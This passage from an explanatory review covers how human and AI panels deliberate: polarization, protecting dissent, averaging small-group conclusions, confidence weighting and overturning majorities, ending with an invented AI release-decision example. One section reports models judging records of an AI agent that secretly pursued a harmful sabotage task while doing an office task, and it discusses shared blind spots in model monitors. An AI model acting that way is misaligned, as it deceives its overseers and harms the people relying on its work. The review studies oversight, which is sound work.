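A panel can circulate reasons before anyone states a score. This should reduce the influence of knowing other members' positions, but it probably won't stop polarization. People who discussed choice dilemmas without revealing their numbers still shifted about as much as people in ordinary discussions. The procedure is more useful for finding out why members shift, since a member who changes her mind at this stage can point to the argument that changed it, though her guesses about what the others think may also have influenced her.

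If one-sided arguments cause the shift, adding arguments for the other side should reduce it. Xia, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Consensus or Diversity?* with 16 students in groups of four, who discussed two Dutch climate policies for 15 minutes each. In one session, an AI found a viewpoint missing from the discussion and argued for it. It drew on personas built from a survey of more than 12,000 people. In the other session, an AI summarized the discussion and looked for common ground.

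Two of the four groups moved further in their initial direction with the AI that sought common ground, while most groups became more moderate with the AI that raised missing views. Students also rated the second AI's effect on the arguments (5.17, against 3.98 for the first AI) higher than its effect on social comparison (4.50, against 3.86). This fits persuasive arguments theory, but the ratings are the students' own impressions, and no group discussed a policy without an AI. Xia and colleagues call the findings descriptive.

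A committee that uses an invented perspective can also wrongly believe it has consulted the people affected. One student in the assembly that Fulay and Roy studied warned that the tool might "stifle diverse voices" by serving as a poor substitute for real ones. In a panel of models, a persona played by another copy of the same model may also have few arguments that the other copies lack.

### Protecting dissent

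Protecting dissent should help only if members are hiding it. Mansuri and colleagues tested this by controlling how often agents stated the majority's answer when they privately disagreed. Discussion brought almost no improvement when agents always conformed in this way. When they never did, only GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion than usual. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so they had little hidden dissent to reveal. A panel can check for hidden dissent by collecting members' private answers as well as their public ones.

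Their mathematical model also suggests discussing a case in pairs. A lone correct agent faces a wrong majority in a larger group, but in a pair its answer is the only one its partner sees. Using pairs also removes the limit on how much hidden dissent a group can tolerate.

In human groups, an AI facilitator can draw out quiet members and question early agreement. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates in a hidden-profile task, where each member's information initially pointed to a different candidate. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, or argued for an alternative when agreement seemed premature. It messaged either the whole group or each member privately, and it did not know the candidates' ratings.

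All three members chose the correct candidate in 32.6% of groups without a facilitator and 56.5% of groups with one, whether the facilitator addressed the whole group or members privately. Members shared an average of 1.7 private facts about the correct candidate without a facilitator and 2.3 when the facilitator addressed the whole group. Private facilitation worked equally well without reliably increasing the number of facts shared (1.9), so new information may not explain the whole improvement.

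Part of the facilitator's apparent benefit may come from how Córdova and colleagues measured success. They counted a group with two right answers and one wrong one as a failure, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. The facilitator may therefore have turned some correct majorities into unanimous groups. The researchers also did not test the summaries, nudges and counterarguments separately, so it is unclear how much the challenges to early agreement contributed.

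### Averaging the conclusions of small groups

A panel can divide into small groups and average their conclusions instead of holding one large discussion. Members can still exchange arguments within their group, and a chance turn in one group's discussion has less effect on the final result. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, three small models from different developers.

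Each of the three models first answered alone several times. The researchers then put one copy of each model in a group and had them chat until they agreed, for at most ten rounds. Each copy had access to its own first answer, but to the others' answers only if they stated them in the chat. Messages averaged about seven words. For a crowd of 36 answers, the researchers compared the average conclusion of the 12 groups with the average of all the first answers.

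The average of the groups' conclusions was more accurate in all four domains. The table also compares each group's conclusion with the average of its three starting answers. The gain is the average improvement divided by how much the improvement varied, so 0.25 means many groups gained little or got worse.

| Task | Independent answers and groups per item | Gain over a group's own average | Best single model compared with the mixed groups |
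|---|---|---|---|
| Counting disks in 14 photographs | 36 answers, 12 groups | 0.40 | Google's model was better |
| Rating 100 machine-learning papers | 18 answers, 6 groups | 0.25 | Anthropic's model was better |
| Rating 25 records of an AI agent committing sabotage | 18 answers, 6 groups | 0.30 | Anthropic's model was ahead, but not reliably |
| Forecasting 44 World Cup results | 12 answers, 4 groups | 0.29 | Google's model was better |

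The sabotage task is the closest to AI oversight. An agent had carried out an office task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, and the models rated its behaviour from 0 (no concerns) to 10 (certainly harmful). Group answers were more accurate than independent ones on 19 of the 25 records. Since all these records contained sabotage, any rise in suspicion would count as an improvement. The models also rated 25 harmless records, where the highest average rating was 2.7 before discussion and 2.8 after, so discussion did not lead to false alarms.

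Groups of three copies of one model did no better than the average of their own first answers, in counting disks or on the 20 papers where the researchers tried this. The copies had as many extra turns as the mixed groups, so extra turns alone can't explain the mixed groups' gains on those two tasks. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on diversity.

That is consistent with persuasive arguments theory, but a simpler explanation is that one model was usually better than the others, so a mixed group could beat its own average just by giving that model more weight. A group of three copies has no better member to follow. Messages of seven words also leave little room for arguments. On the disk task, agents that saw only each other's numbers improved too, though less than those that talked. Checking whether the groups' conclusions moved towards the best model's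 answers would help to separate these explanations.

The World Cup gain could come partly from polarization, because groups that start out too cautious can score better by becoming more extreme, even for a bad reason. The market's favourite won 35 of the 44 events, or about 80%. If forecasters gave every favourite a 65% chance, their average Brier score would be 0.8 × 0.35² + 0.2 × 0.65² = 0.18. Moving every forecast to 75% would improve it to 0.16, even if the groups had learned nothing about the teams.

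The best single model would have done even better than the mixed group in three of the four domains, but which model was best depended on the task. Google's model was the most accurate on disks and football and the least accurate on sabotage. A mixed group is a reasonable choice when nobody knows in advance which model to trust.

Panels that mix different models can still share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine different models judged how pairs of sentences were related, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. Removing a judge raised the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. The majority was wrong more often when the judges disagreed, so disagreement was still a useful sign of error.

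### Why debate often adds little to a vote

These gains seem to conflict with the studies in which debate added little to a vote, but the tasks and the scoring were different. Suppose three models rate a record of sabotage at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, then agree on 8. If the ratings count as probabilities, the Brier score improves from 0.09 for the initial average of 7 to 0.04 for the agreed 8. But if any rating above 5 counts as a vote for sabotage, the vote is 3 to 0 before and after the discussion. Small movements in the right direction can improve an average without improving a majority vote, which requires enough members to change sides.

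The groups also had different members. Hao and colleagues used five copies of GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions and found that the majority answer was as accurate after debate as after reflection. In the study of deliberative crowds, copies also gained nothing from discussion, even when estimating numbers. Debate is therefore more likely to help when different models estimate a quantity than when copies choose among fixed answers. To show whether the task or the mix of models matters more, an experiment would need to test both kinds of group on both kinds of task.

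Token use also matters when choosing a procedure. In the GPT-4o experiment, a vote among five copies used 3,500 tokens per question, compared with 700 for a single answer, and raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.2%. Reflection added about 1,000 tokens and another 1.1 points, while full debate added about 3,500 tokens for the same gain.

### Calibrated confidence

Weighting answers by the agents' stated confidence should make debate more accurate if agents are more confident when they are right. Suppose 60% of answers are right. If right answers have an average confidence of 8 out of 10 and wrong ones 6, right answers carry 0.6 × 8 / (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6), or 67%, of the total weight. If both have the same average confidence, the share stays at 60%, so weighting would do little for agents like the Ministral agents that ended debates equally sure whether they were right or wrong.

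Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state calibrated confidence and to use their peers' confidence when revising an answer. Debates between the trained models, which also began with deliberately varied answers, were 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of untrained models, though some of that gain may come from the training itself. A fairer baseline is models trained only to pick the best answer from a similarly varied set. The models trained to use confidence did better than these in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of about 1.6 points.

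Lin and Hooi calibrated the debating models' confidence without retraining them, using a separate set of questions with known answers. When Phi-4 corrected GPT-4o-mini on general knowledge questions, Phi-4's initial confidence had averaged 81 and GPT-4o-mini's 72. Confidence can therefore help a pair decide whose answer to follow. Debate was still not always the best choice. On one test of hard arithmetic, Phi-4 alone was right 76% of the time, slightly more often than in any of its debates with GPT-4o-mini.

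Both methods need many questions with known answers. Committees that decide whether to release AI systems may have few comparable past cases, so they can't easily check whether an adviser who says "90%" is right 90% of the time.

### When to overturn a majority

In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different developers debated 1,754 questions and ended with a 2 to 1 split on 686 of them. The lone model was right in 25.5% of these splits. Always siding with it would have made the panel much less accurate, but siding with it only when it was right could have raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%.

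The researchers trained a small statistical model on records of the debates. Its inputs included how much agreement each side's reasoning had received, whether the minority had introduced new arguments, and how often agents had changed sides. The researchers also had GPT-4o read the debates and choose a side.

| Rule | Wrong majorities overturned | Correct majorities overturned | Net change in accuracy |
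|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | -19.2 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | -1.4 points |
| Trained program | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

He and colleagues argue that GPT-4o did badly because it shared the debaters' blind spots. It was also much less cautious, overturning 164 majorities to the program's 48. The researchers had set the program to overturn a majority only when its confidence was fairly high, so a judge with a similar threshold might have done better. They also chose a separate threshold for each set of questions after seeing the results on that set. With one threshold for all the questions, the gain was 1.1 points.

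The results support looking at how a majority formed before trusting it. They don't give release committees a rule to use directly, because the program learned from questions with known answers.

### A worked release decision

Suppose three people and three copies of one model must decide whether an AI system is safe to release. They all read the same test results and rate the proposal to release it from -3 (certainly do not release) to +3 (certainly release), with 0 as neutral. The ratings in this example are invented.

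Before any discussion, each member privately records a rating, a probability that the system has a serious flaw, and every reason for the rating, with the test or document that supports each reason. During the discussion, someone notes who introduces each argument. Afterwards, each member again gives a private rating and probability. They also report which argument, if any, changed their rating, and what they think the group concluded.

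The committee also needs a reflection control. It can rerun each model copy from its first answer, but it can't restart a person, so the people reread the test results and rate the proposal again before the meeting. The instructions should be the same in both conditions, because wording alone can change answers. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer hard science questions again, it changed 8.8% of its answers after a neutral instruction and 16.7% after an instruction to reconsider.

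| Member | First rating | Second rating, alone | Rating after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Person 2 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Person 3 | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| Copy 1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Copy 2 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Copy 3 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Average | +0.67 | +1.17 | +2.00 |

The committee initially leaned towards release and ended further in that direction, so it polarized. Its average rose by 1.33, but it also rose by 0.50 when members answered alone, which leaves about 0.83 for the discussion. Without that control, the committee would have attributed the copies' whole rise to the discussion, although most of it happened without any peers.

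The written reasons help to explain the rest. Suppose Person 3 first objected that nobody had tested the system with internet access. If a colleague pointed her to such a test and she checked it, she had a new and relevant reason to change her mind. If she changed her rating after hearing only that the other five favoured release, perceived consensus is the more likely cause. In that case, the committee should reopen the objection, because nobody has answered it.

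The three copies provide less assurance than three independent reviewers. Suppose the model's training has an 8% chance of leaving it unable to recognize a particular flaw, so every copy misses it. Otherwise, each copy has a separate 2% chance of missing it. Any one copy then misses the flaw about 10% of the time, and all three miss it about 8% of the time. Three independent reviewers who each missed it 10% of the time would all miss it only 0.1% of the time.

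The example assumes a large shared blind spot, but Batra and colleagues found in their experiments that three copies that had debated counted as little more than one effective independent voter. The committee could therefore treat the copies' average first rating as one opinion and use their individual answers to check how stable that opinion is. This can change the outcome when, for example, two people oppose release and one person and all three copies support it. Release wins by 4 votes to 2 if each copy has a vote, but the vote is tied at 2 to 2 if the copies share one.

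A majority vote may also be the wrong rule when one mistake is much worse than the other. Let p be the probability of a serious flaw, and suppose that releasing a flawed system is nine times as costly as delaying a sound one. Delay is the better choice when:

9 × p > 1 × (1 - p)

A committee has good reason to wait whenever p, the probability that the system is flawed, is above 10%, so it could have reason to wait even if it is 85% sure that the system is sound. It should therefore check a lone member's specific objection before outvoting her, especially if the check is easy. If two more copies of the same model dismiss the objection, p should fall only slightly, whereas a new test of the suspected flaw could lower it much more.
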